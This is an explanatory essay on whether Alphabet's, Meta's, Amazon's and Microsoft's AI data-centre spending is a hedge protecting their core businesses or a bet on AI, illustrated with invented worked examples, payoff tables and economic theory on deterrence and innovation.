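# Big Tech's AI data-centre spending: an existential bet, or a hedge that protects the core business?

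## What the companies are spending, and what "bet" and "hedge" mean

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle run many of the world's largest data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Analysts call these American technology companies hyperscalers. The four biggest spenders, all but Oracle, put about $410 billion into buildings, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Together they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, an increase of more than three quarters.

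All five had large and profitable businesses before this spending began. Some people see the data centres as a hedge that protects the companies if AI starts to take customers away from search engines, social networks and conventional software. Others see them as a bet on AI large enough to decide the companies' future. A third group thinks both words are too dramatic, because the companies are building much of the capacity to fill contracts that customers have already signed.

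### Where the profits come from

Alphabet owns Google and YouTube and makes most of its money from advertising. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google Search and related services brought in $63.4 billion of the company's $127.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud, which rents computing and software to other organisations, brought in $30.7 billion and has been growing much faster. Most of the profit still comes from the older business. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the division that holds Search and YouTube earned $39.2 billion before interest and tax, compared with $11.1 billion for Cloud.

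Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and almost all of its revenue comes from advertisements shown to their users. Amazon makes most of its profit from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rather than from its shop. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS made less than a quarter of the company's sales but $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating income, according to figures in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Microsoft sells software subscriptions, mainly to businesses, and runs the Azure cloud. Oracle sells database software and support for it, and has a smaller but growing cloud business.

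A company's core business is the established one that earns most of its profit. For Alphabet and Meta that is advertising, and an AI data centre is at least partly a separate venture. Renting out computers is already a main source of Amazon's profit and a large part of Microsoft's business. "Protecting the core business" therefore means different things for different companies, and an argument that works for Google Search may not apply to Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

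### The spending, company by company

Amazon has the largest plan. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported capital spending of $128 billion in 2025 and $220 billion for 2026, which Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had raised from $200 billion in July. The total includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, so it somewhat overstates spending on AI data centres. Amazon has not given a figure for 2027, but its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, expects a significant increase, according to 陆 (2026), in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

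Rijo's quarterly figures and growth rates imply that Alphabet spent about $91 billion in 2025. It spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would have to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan of $195–205 billion for the year.

Alphabet's 2027 spending is also sometimes put at $300 billion or more, but the source of that figure is unclear. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gives $300 billion without attributing it to anyone, and adds that Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, promised more detail on capital spending in the fourth quarter. 李, in *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调*, reported that the technology analyst Robert Castellano predicted in July that Alphabet would keep its wording about 2027 spending close to $300 billion, which implies that the company had already said something similar. 李 also reported a Deutsche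 Bank forecast of about $325 billion, up from the bank's earlier $250 billion. The figure close to $300 billion may well be Alphabet's own, but the evidence for that is second-hand.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects the company to spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so its calendar 2025 spending has to be estimated by subtracting the other three companies' spending from the $410 billion total, which leaves roughly $120 billion. Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In late 2025, it expected to spend $70–72 billion that year, Newsday reported.

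| Company | 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Indications for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | about $220bn | "significant" increase (company) |
| Alphabet | about $91bn | $195–205bn | about $300bn (origin unclear); about $325bn (Deutsche Bank) |
| Microsoft | roughly $120bn (by subtraction) | about $170bn | – |
| Meta | $70–72bn (company forecast) | $135–145bn | – |
| These four together | about $410bn | $720–740bn | – |

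Oracle spends less than any of these four. In July, 李 reported an estimate that all five companies together would spend $745–775 billion in 2026, but Amazon and Alphabet have both raised their plans since, so that range is probably now too low. Gerut cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who expects the technology sector as a whole to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

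The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. Meta's figure includes principal repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases made with borrowed money (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026). Microsoft's total for the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion, but its cash spending was only $39.4 billion (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). Small differences between companies mean little when the choice of measure changes one company's quarterly figure by nearly $6 billion.

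### What they buy

About 60% of Alphabet's spending goes to servers, the racks of computers that hold the AI chips, and 40% to data centres and networking equipment. On a plan of $200 billion, that is about $120 billion for servers and $80 billion for buildings, power supply, cooling, and the cables and switches that connect the servers.

The split matters because land and buildings, the smaller part of the spending, can serve for decades, while servers lose much of their value within a few years as faster chips come out. Microsoft's spending leans further towards short-lived assets. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reported that about three quarters of its third-quarter total went on them, mainly on processors. Higher memory prices pushed up the bill.

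### Cash and profit in a small invented company

Marlow, an invented company, runs a website where estate agents pay to advertise homes. In one year, the agents pay Marlow $100 million, and it spends $60 million on wages, rent, tax and other running costs. The remaining $40 million is its operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it pays for long-lived assets.

Marlow then builds a small data centre for $50 million. It spends $30 million on servers and $20 million on the building and its network, the same proportions as Alphabet. That $50 million is capital expenditure, or capex, which means money spent on long-lived assets. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so Marlow's is negative $10 million. It has to cover the shortfall from savings, lenders or new shareholders.

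Marlow's profit looks much healthier than its cash flow because accountants spread the $50 million over the years that the assets should last, instead of charging it against profit all at once. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If the servers last five years and everything else lasts twenty, depreciation is $6 million a year on the servers and $1 million on the rest. Marlow therefore reports a profit of $33 million in the same year that it ran $10 million short of cash. Similarly, Alphabet had a profit of $26.2 billion and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

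Suppose Marlow keeps spending $50 million every year while its income stays the same. By the fifth year, depreciation on five sets of servers and buildings has risen to $35 million, and profit has fallen to $5 million. Heavy spending reduces cash first and profit later, so a company can look comfortable on profit for some years before anyone learns whether the new assets earn enough to cover their cost.

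Part of any year's capex only keeps the present business running. If Marlow spends $5 million of its $50 million replacing worn-out machines that run its website, that $5 million is maintenance capex. The other $45 million, meant to bring in new profit, is growth capex. Companies seldom publish this split, and it is hard to work out when a search engine needs AI servers just to stay as good as its rivals.

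Now suppose a bank signs a contract to rent part of the data centre for $8 million a year over five years. This gives Marlow a backlog of $40 million, which is revenue that customers have contracted to pay for services not yet delivered. A year later, $8 million has become revenue and the backlog is $32 million. Marlow has to pay for electricity, staff and machines before it makes any profit, and it depends on the bank still being able to pay. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to 格隆汇. Companies also sign purchase commitments, which are promises to buy equipment, power or services in future years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments.

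### Hedge, bet, insurance, option

A hedge is spending that pays off if the core business is harmed, which limits the total loss. Spending that does this is a hedge whatever the buyer's motive.

Suppose Marlow's website is worth $400 million if people keep looking for homes on websites and $100 million if they switch to AI assistants. Marlow spends $50 million on a data centre to run its own assistant, and the data centre proves to be worth $120 million if people switch and $20 million if they don't. After subtracting the $50 million, Marlow as a whole is worth $170 million instead of $100 million if people switch, and $370 million instead of $400 million if they don't. The data centre is a hedge because it lowers Marlow's value by $30 million in the good outcome and raises it by $70 million in the bad one.

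If Marlow instead rents the capacity to its own estate agents, who can pay only while the website is bringing them buyers, the data centre is worth $120 million when the website thrives and $20 million when it fails. The cost is the same and, if the two outcomes are equally likely, so is the average return. But Marlow ends up with either $470 million or $70 million, and its worst case is worse than if it had built nothing. This is a bet because it gains if one outcome occurs, loses if it does not, and offsets no other loss. An existential bet is one so large and hard to reverse that its failure would threaten the company's independence or most of its value. Marlow can survive losing $50 million, but it might not survive the project's failure if it had borrowed $400 million to fund it.

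In the third case, people switch to AI assistants, but to a rival's. The website is worth $100 million and Marlow's data centre $20 million, so the hedge has failed in the situation Marlow bought it for. Finance people call this basis risk, the danger that a hedge and the thing it is meant to protect against do not move together. Data centres protect Alphabet from a decline in search only if Alphabet's own AI products, or the rent it collects from more successful AI companies, replace some of the lost revenue.

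Insurance is narrower than a hedge. The buyer pays a premium, usually small relative to the thing insured, and the insurer is contractually bound to pay if the loss occurs. Nobody owes Alphabet anything if Google Search declines. Alphabet's spending also seems large for a premium. Rijo calculates that its third-quarter capex exceeded the operating income of the division that holds Search and YouTube by about $12.2 billion. Unlike a premium, though, capex buys data centres that keep working and may cover their costs. A closer equivalent would be depreciation and running costs, less whatever the capacity earns. Alphabet's depreciation for the quarter was $8.4 billion, much less than its capex, but it will rise as the new servers enter service.

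An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later on known terms. If Marlow pays $2 million to reserve a site and a grid connection, and decides next year whether to build, it can lose at most $2 million. Once it has ordered the servers, it has invested in that part of the project and no longer holds an option on it.

In discussions of AI spending, "hedge" often stands for any of these, and for a few things that are none of them, such as keeping up with competitors and diversification. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, says the companies refuse to slow down because compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models, is important to capability and competitive advantage. That may be right, but a company under the same pressure could still be making a ruinous bet. Diversification, or adding a second line of business, reduces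 risk only to the extent that the two lines have their bad years at different times. Executives also don't always describe the spending as protection. Jassy told investors that AI was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity that would permanently change Amazon's size, as 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

### Four questions that separate the views

The same data centre can be a hedge for one company and a bet for another, depending on the company's circumstances. Four questions are usually enough to tell which it is.

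1. What is the spending for? Servers that keep Google Search or Instagram's advertising competitive support the hedge view. Servers for customers with signed contracts support the view that this is ordinary building. Capacity that a company builds ahead of any known use, in the hope that demand will come, looks most like a bet.

2. How large is it against the cash available? A company that pays for its data centres out of operating cash flow can be wrong and carry on. One that depends on lenders and new shareholders needs them to stay confident, and they may lose confidence at the moment when AI revenue disappoints.

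3. Can the company reverse it? Stopping next year's orders, moving servers to other work and selling a half-finished site all limit the loss. Long leases and purchase commitments make it harder to limit, even if capex itself falls quickly.

4. Would its losses arrive together with losses in the core business? If AI disappoints while advertising holds up, Alphabet and Meta lose money on servers and keep the businesses that paid for them. If the disappointment comes with a recession, advertisers cut their budgets in the same months. Amazon and Microsoft are exposed in another way, because a fall in demand for AI computing would also hit the cloud businesses that the new data centres are meant to enlarge.

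## The case that the spending is a hedge

On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, Ross Sandler, an analyst at Barclays, asked whether the big cloud companies were about to build too many data centres. He said the companies had been short of capacity a year earlier and might have too much a year later if spending kept growing so fast. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call* transcript, 2024).

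Pichai gave two reasons. Alphabet uses AI in Search, YouTube and its cloud business, so falling behind in AI would hurt all three. And if Alphabet built too much, it could use the surplus elsewhere in the company, because the equipment has many uses and lasts a long time. Most versions of the hedge view use the same reasoning, that losing part of the money spent on excess capacity is better than risking the main business by spending too little.

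The point about long life applies more to buildings than to servers, and Ruth Porat, then finance chief, said on the same call that servers were the largest part of the quarter's capex.

Alphabet's capex has also roughly quadrupled since Pichai spoke. It was $13 billion that quarter, while the division that holds Search and YouTube had an operating income of $29.7 billion, so Alphabet invested 44 cents for every dollar of the division's operating income. By the third quarter of 2026 capex had reached $51.4 billion, as Subhani reports, or $1.31 for every dollar. Pichai may still be right, but a judgement about spending $13 billion a quarter doesn't automatically apply to $51.4 billion.

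### Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar argument in the same week of 2024. He said on a podcast that there was a real chance many companies were overbuilding, and that they might all have spent "some number of billions of dollars more than we had to". But NBC DFW also quotes him as calling the spending rational, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed in the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

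A year later, Zuckerberg gave a larger figure on an episode of the Access podcast dated 18 September 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). "If we end up misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", he said, that would be very unfortunate, but "the risk is higher on the other side" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, and Molla, *Zuckerberg*). He was worried that superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people, might be possible in three years, and that a company that had planned its data centres for a date five years away would not be ready.

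Zuckerberg was describing a loss he would risk, not predicting one. He did tell the same interviewer that AI was quite possibly a bubble, according to Molla. Meta had just promised to invest at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028, although its finance chief, Susan Li, later said this figure covered business operations as well as data centres.

The hypothetical sum has since become real. In October 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had committed up to $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anyone could tell him it would work, according to *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026). Meta's capex forecasts for 2025 and 2026 total $205 billion to $217 billion, so the couple of hundred billion dollars it might misspend is about two years of its capital spending.

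### Three outcomes, and a fourth

Zuckerberg set out the reasoning most fully in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Some people expected superintelligence within a few years, he said, and others thought it would take five years, seven years or longer. Meta would build early so as to be "prepared for the most optimistic cases". He then described what would happen to the data centres in three situations:

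- Superintelligence comes soon, and Meta has the compute to take advantage of it.
- It takes longer, and Meta uses the spare compute in its core business, to choose better posts and advertisements for its users.
- Meta has more than it can use for either purpose, so it slows new building for a while and grows into what it has.

This did little to reassure investors. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reported that Meta's shares plunged on fears that the investments would not pay off.

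Some evidence supports the plan to use spare compute in the core business. Zuckerberg said that Facebook, Instagram and the advertising system were short of compute because Meta was diverting so much to newer projects. As an example, Li said that Meta's largest advertising models cost too much to run every time somebody opens an app, so the company uses them to train smaller models for daily use. The core business could evidently use more compute, but Li's example also shows that each addition has to improve ad placement enough to cover its cost.

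Gizmodo's *Zuck Acknowledges Meta Might Not Use AI Investments for New AI* (2025) asked whether data centres on this scale might be overkill if they only speed up Facebook and Instagram. Li said on the call that every part of Meta's capex would grow in 2026, but that the needs of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its most advanced AI, were growing the most. If the lab's research disappoints, the advertising system would have to absorb capacity that Meta had sized for that research.

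In answer to an analyst, Zuckerberg said that in the worst of the three outcomes Meta would have built a couple of years too early, with "some loss and depreciation". If Meta's purchases have the same mix and lifetimes as Marlow's data centre, two idle years would use up two fifths of the servers' cost and a tenth of the rest, or 28% of the total. That is roughly $39 billion on spending of $140 billion, the middle of Meta's plan for 2026.

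This estimate is pessimistic in assuming that a whole year's purchases sit idle, and optimistic in assuming that two-year-old servers are still worth three fifths of their price after better chips have come out. Even so, a $39 billion loss is less than two quarters of Meta's operating income, which Gerut puts at $22.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, before a $10 billion legal settlement. A company can survive a loss of that size, which is much of what people mean by calling the spending a hedge.

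Zuckerberg's list leaves out a fourth outcome, in which superintelligence comes soon and another company has it. Meta would then have paid for the data centres and still lost users and advertisers. This is basis risk again, and the outcome is much worse than building too early. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, have talked on a podcast about their finance chief's warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

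Li also said Meta was trying to keep its choices open by preparing sites where it could add capacity quickly and by making partnerships that give it "option value". The servers it has already bought don't give it that flexibility. Meta's capex rose from $19.4 billion in the quarter Li was discussing to $34.9 billion a year later, while its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion.

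In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg talked more about revenue than he had before. He listed improvements to the core business, personal agents (AI programs that carry out tasks for their users), and sales to other businesses, possibly including compute. Agents could serve as a hedge by replacing advertising revenue if people start to shop through AI. Better advertising is valuable only while people still look at ads, so it mostly helps cover the cost of the data centres as long as the advertising business holds up.

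### What the spending insures against

A simple table helps separate the dangers. It uses a hypothetical company whose core business is worth $2,500 billion. If AI advances fast and the company has spent little on it, competitors take half of that value. The company can avoid the loss by spending $300 billion. For simplicity, the table assumes that light spending costs nothing, heavy spending always works, and the data centres have no other use.

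| | Spends heavily | Spends lightly |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances fast | $2,200bn | $1,250bn |
| AI slows | $2,200bn | $2,500bn |

These assumptions are chosen for easy arithmetic, although the size is about right for Alphabet. Its shares fell by as much as 13% after its October 2026 results. Subhani says the fall wiped out $500 billion, which implies that the company was worth around $3.8 trillion beforehand.

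The company that spends heavily ends up with $2,200 billion whether or not AI slows. The one that spends lightly ends up with $300 billion more if AI slows and $950 billion less if it doesn't. So the heavy spending is a hedge against disruption by AI, and the premium is the $300 billion the company gives up if AI slows.

The spending gives no protection against an AI slowdown. In that case the core business is safe without the data centres, and the premium is gone. Homeowners don't usually regret insuring a house that never burned down, but an investor who mainly fears that demand for AI will disappoint is paying for insurance that doesn't cover that risk. Supporters and critics of the spending often argue about different outcomes, because supporters are thinking about the top row of the table and critics about the bottom one.

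The most optimistic assumption in the table is that heavy spending always saves the core business. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that a technology can transform the economy and still attract too much investment while companies are installing it. Fast progress in AI therefore does not guarantee that any particular builder of data centres will do well. If heavy spending saves the core business only half the time, the average result in the top left of the table falls from $2,200 billion to $1,575 billion.

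### How large the danger has to be

Whether a hedge is worth buying depends on its price. The spending pays for itself, on average, if

*fall in the chance of disruption × share of the core business at risk × value of the core business > cost*

Under the same assumptions, disruption would destroy half of a $2,500 billion business, or $1,250 billion. The spending costs $300 billion, which is 24% of that loss, so to break even it has to cut the chance of disruption by at least 24 percentage points, for example from 40% to 16%. If the spending removes the danger completely, as in the table, it breaks even when the chance of fast AI progress is 24%. If it works only half the time, that chance has to be 48%.

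The result is very sensitive to what goes in:

| Share of the core business at risk | Cost of $100bn | Cost of $300bn | Cost of $500bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 points | 48 points | 80 points |
| 50% | 8 points | 24 points | 40 points |
| 75% | 5 points | 16 points | 27 points |

The spending is easy to justify for someone who thinks AI could take three quarters of a search business and $100 billion would make a real difference, but almost impossible for someone who thinks a quarter is at risk and the bill will come to $500 billion. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and, if reports are right, will spend $300 billion in 2027, for a total of about $500 billion. Only part of that is for protecting Search, because much of the capacity serves cloud customers.

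The cost is hard to pin down because servers wear out and have to be replaced. The value of a business reflects all the profit that investors expect it ever to make, so the cost should include all the spending needed to protect it. If 60% of the $300 billion goes on servers that last five years, the company has to spend another $180 billion every five years. At a discount rate of 8% a year, which is how much investors mark down money that they will pay or receive later, replacing the servers for ever adds about $380 billion to the cost in today's money. To be worthwhile, the spending would then have to reduce the chance of disruption by about 55 percentage points, instead of 24. Cheaper chips or any income from the servers would lower that figure.

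Zuckerberg's fallback plans, however, strengthen the case for a hedge by reducing the loss if AI slows. Suppose Meta leaves its data centres idle for two years, then finds enough use for them to recover the rest of their cost. It would lose 28% of $300 billion, or $84 billion, instead of the whole amount. If the hedge works fully when AI advances fast, the spending would now break even with only an 8% chance of fast progress.

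So the same hedge can look cheap or very expensive even if the likelihood of disruption stays the same. Much depends on what happens to the servers in years when the company doesn't need them and in years when it has to replace them. This alone can lead people who expect the same future for AI to reach different conclusions about the spending.

This calculation leaves out the fear of a large loss. Homeowners pay more for insurance than fires cost on average because losing a house would ruin them. Alphabet's shareholders have less reason to want the company to pay more than the break-even price for a hedge, because they can also own shares in the companies that might disrupt it. Its managers may be more willing to pay extra, since their jobs and reputations depend on one company.

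### Why one company's spending raises another's

The danger AI poses to a company comes largely from its rivals, and it grows when they spend more. People can switch from one AI assistant to another in seconds, so a company's system has to be good compared with its rivals' systems, and one that would have led the field last year may lose customers this year. Subhani explains the connection with data centres through scaling laws, which are regular mathematical relationships between the resources that go into an AI model and how well it performs. If a rival buys more compute, it can probably train a better model, so a company that doesn't add compute of its own falls behind.

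Suppose two companies are competing for the $1,250 billion of business at risk, and each one's chance of winning it equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $10 billion, each has an even chance. Either could then spend another $1 billion and raise its chance by about 2.4 percentage points, which is worth about $30 billion. The other has the same incentive. They stop only when each is spending about $312 billion, because at that point another $1 billion adds 0.08 of a percentage point, worth $1 billion. Each still has an even chance, as it did when both were spending $10 billion.

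A rival's spending doesn't always have this effect. Companies match each other most eagerly when they are close together. If one company had already spent $900 billion, the other's best option would be to spend about $160 billion and accept a much smaller chance.

Economists often reduce this kind of race to a choice between two actions. In the next table, companies A and B each decide whether to restrain spending or build heavily. The invented figures show what each company is worth at the end, with A's value first.

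| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 100 / 100 | 40 / 110 |
| A builds | 110 / 40 | 80 / 80 |

If B holds back its spending, A gets 110 by building and 100 by holding back too. If B builds, A gets 80 by building and 40 by holding back. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 80 each, although they would have had 100 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

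A gains only 10 by building if B holds back, but saves 40 by building if B goes ahead. The reason to build is therefore mostly defensive, which fits how Pichai and Zuckerberg talk. It also means that each company's decision can be sensible even if the total spending is wasteful.

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made a similar argument in July 2024, describing a "cycle of competitive escalation" in which waiting was too risky for the cloud companies. NBC DFW reported that he took the remarks Pichai and Zuckerberg made a few days later as confirmation that game theory and the fear of missing out were driving the spending more than revenue or actual use. He accepted their account of the companies' motives but found it worrying.

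Subhani calls the race a game of chicken that nobody can quit. Chicken is a slightly different game, in which two drivers head towards each other to see who will swerve. Each has a reason to quit if the other won't, so each tries to convince the other that it will keep going. The race would be chicken if building by both companies were a disaster that left each with 30. A company that was sure its rival would build would then do better to restrain its own spending and keep 40. Which game the companies are in depends on how bad the result would be if they all built too much. Apple, which has spent far less and runs some of its AI on Google's chips, has so far behaved as if it could safely hold back.

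### Building early to keep others out

A company might also build early to discourage its rivals from building. Michael Spence, in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (1977), described an established company that keeps more capacity than it needs. Suppose a newcomer would have to spend $30 billion to enter the market and could expect to earn $40 billion against a small established company. If that company instead had enough spare capacity to flood the market and push prices down, the newcomer could expect only $20 billion and would stay away. The spare capacity would then protect the profit on the rest of the company's business, even if it looked wasteful on its own.

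Avinash Dixit, in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), asked why a newcomer should believe an established company's threat to flood the market. Doing so would hurt the company too, so once a rival had entered, the company might prefer to share the market. Dixit's answer was that building a plant in advance can make the threat credible. Once the company has paid for the plant, producing more costs it only labour and materials, so it will produce more if a rival enters. But this works only for capacity that the company would use after the rival entered. In Dixit's main model, the company has no reason to build plant that would stand idle whether or not a rival entered.

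The deterrence argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the hedge view. Capacity deters rivals less if its owner can easily use it for something else, yet Pichai and Zuckerberg reassure shareholders that their companies can move spare capacity to other work or slow down. Both claims can be partly true, since a company that has already bought its servers can still cancel next year's orders, but the same dollar cannot fully deter rivals and also remain fully flexible.

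Deterrence hasn't kept newcomers out of AI. Anthropic, a young company whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini, is among more than 100 large Google Cloud customers that run AI on Google's own chips, according to Subhani. Renting capacity to a competitor is hard to reconcile with a plan to deter it. But it may still be a sensible hedge, because if people leave Google's products for Anthropic's, Alphabet gets some of the money back as rent.

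### Whether a company wants to replace its own business

Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, writes that Zuckerberg and Wang want AI agents to shop on behalf of Meta's users. These agents could disrupt the advertising business that is paying for them, because there is little need for advertisements when an agent can find the right pair of shoes by itself.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained why established companies might hold back from products that would replace their existing ones. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from advertising and could earn $120 billion from shopping agents instead. It would gain only $20 billion, because the new profit would replace the old. A newcomer that could earn $50 billion from the same invention would gain all of it, so it has a stronger reason to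 invent. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached the opposite conclusion in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) by asking what happens if the established company doesn't act. Suppose the newcomer would then get the invention and cut the established company's profit to $40 billion. Getting the invention first is now worth $80 billion to the established company, the difference between the $120 billion it would earn with the invention and the $40 billion it would earn if the newcomer had it. That is more than the $50 billion the newcomer would earn, so the established company should be willing to outbid it. The result holds whenever a monopoly would earn more than two competing companies combined.

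The hedge view holds only if Gilbert and Newbery's reasoning applies. In their model, though, the invention comes with a patent that lets its holder keep everyone else out, and a data centre gives no such right. If a rival will launch its shopping agent whatever Meta does, Meta can choose only between $40 billion without an agent and perhaps $60 billion with one. Building the agent is still worthwhile, but it is worth $20 billion instead of $80 billion, so Meta should be willing to spend correspondingly less on it.

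Jennifer Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983), studied a race in which nobody knows when the breakthrough will come. The established company keeps earning its old profit until then, so it has less reason than a challenger to hurry. If the invention is important enough to wipe out the old product, the established company invests less than the challenger. Zuckerberg's remark about three years and five years suggests that he thinks the date is largely out of Meta's hands. An executive who believes that loses most of the reason to hold back, because waiting would not prolong the old business.

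### The last dollar

The argument for a hedge can justify almost any sum if it is applied loosely. $300 billion looks modest next to a core business worth trillions of dollars, and next year $500 billion will too. There are two ways to limit how much spending the argument can justify.

The hedge argument justifies spending only up to a limit, because spending can't reduce the chance of disruption below zero. If the initial chance is 20% and half of a $2,500 billion business is at risk, even perfect protection is worth only $250 billion. Spending $300 billion would be a mistake even if it worked perfectly, unless the data centres also earned money in other ways.

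The other approach is to judge the last dollar instead of the total. Suppose that the first $100 billion cuts the chance of disruption by 15 percentage points, the second by 7 and the third by 2, and that each $100 billion has to cut it by 8 points to pay for itself. The full $300 billion breaks even, because it cuts the chance by 24 points, but only the first $100 billion pays for itself. The company should stop there, which would leave it $87.5 billion better off than spending the full amount. The claim that underinvesting is riskier than overinvesting can be true even if the last $200 billion isn't worth spending, because it compares spending far too little with spending far too much.

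Pichai told analysts in 2024 that Alphabet obsesses over every dollar, and Meta has a way to judge additional spending in its advertising business. Li described an annual list of projects that need staff and compute, after which the company checks whether more people respond to the ads. This comes close to measuring the return on each additional dollar. It is much harder to do for the search for superintelligence, where there may be nothing to measure until the work has succeeded or failed, and Li said Meta's needs were growing the most there. Meta can therefore measure returns best on its advertising spending, which is already the easiest to defend.

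Checking whether the last dollar was worth spending doesn't show whether the race made anyone safer. In the contest over $1,250 billion, each company's last $1 billion was worth exactly what it cost, so both passed the test. But together they had spent $625 billion, and neither had improved its chances. If all the hyperscalers raise their spending in step, each may be acting sensibly without any of them becoming safer.

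Supporters of the hedge view have some good replies to this. A company can't make its rivals restrain their spending, and an agreement among competitors to limit capacity would probably be illegal in the United States. On the figures in the matrix, a company that doesn't build while its rival does ends up with 40, and the rival gets 110. The spending also doesn't simply cancel out, as it does in the contest, if it improves products. Meta's gain from better advertising models, for example, doesn't depend on Google doing worse. Li reported in July 2026 that several improvements to those models had together raised conversions, the purchases and other responses that advertisers pay for, by 15.7% on Facebook.

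The companies may also be protecting themselves as a group against newcomers. If Alphabet and Meta match each other's spending, neither gains on the other, but both may stay ahead of an AI lab that would otherwise take customers from both. This argument is weakened by the labs' ability to rent much of their compute from the hyperscalers, since some of the spending meant to hold them off also helps them compete.

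## The case that the spending is a full bet on AI

Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, had an operating income of $39.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's capital expenditure that quarter was $51.4 billion. If the purpose was to protect Search and YouTube, Alphabet spent $12.2 billion more on protecting them than their whole division earned. People who see the data centres as a full bet on AI offer a simpler explanation: Alphabet is trying to build something bigger than Search.

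Rijo's comparison is rough. Operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which uses no cash. But even if all of Alphabet's $8.4 billion of depreciation belonged to Google Services, the division's operating income before depreciation would be only $47.5 billion, still less than the capex.

A more serious problem is that much of the new capacity serves cloud customers. If half of it did, Alphabet would have spent $25.7 billion on its own products, or 66 cents for every dollar that Google Services earned, and the gap would disappear. But the half serving cloud customers would not protect Search. The comparison therefore makes it hard to explain all the spending as defence. It does not show whether the rest is a bet on AI or ordinary investment in capacity for customers.

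Meta is a cleaner case because it has no large cloud business. Its apps earned $17.1 billion in the same quarter, or $27 billion before a large legal settlement, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Its capex was $34.9 billion, or $1.29 for every dollar its apps earned before the settlement, almost the same as Alphabet's $1.31. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue. This test doesn't work for Amazon or Microsoft, because renting out computers is already part of their core business.

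One year of very high spending is weak evidence of a full bet, because a company can sensibly spend more than a year's profit to save a business that will earn money for decades. It can't do so every year, though. If Google Services earned $39.2 billion every quarter and Alphabet spent $51.4 billion every quarter to protect it, shareholders would be better off if Alphabet let the business decline. Eventually the spending has to fall, the core business has to grow a lot, or AI has to bring in new revenue.

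The spending is not falling yet. Alphabet's capex at least doubled from a year earlier in each of the first three quarters of 2026. If its capex reaches $300 billion in 2027, it will be nearly twice what Google Services earns in a year at its current rate.

### What the leaders want

In April 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta was on track to deliver "personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta (2026), *Meta Reports First Quarter 2026 Results*). In July he told investors that Meta was the only major company whose primary goal was to put superintelligence directly into people's hands. By October, Meta had released Muse Wonder, which he called its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable available (Meta (2026), *Meta Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results*). If Meta only wanted to keep Instagram's advertising competitive, it could probably use a less ambitious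 model or rent one from another company.

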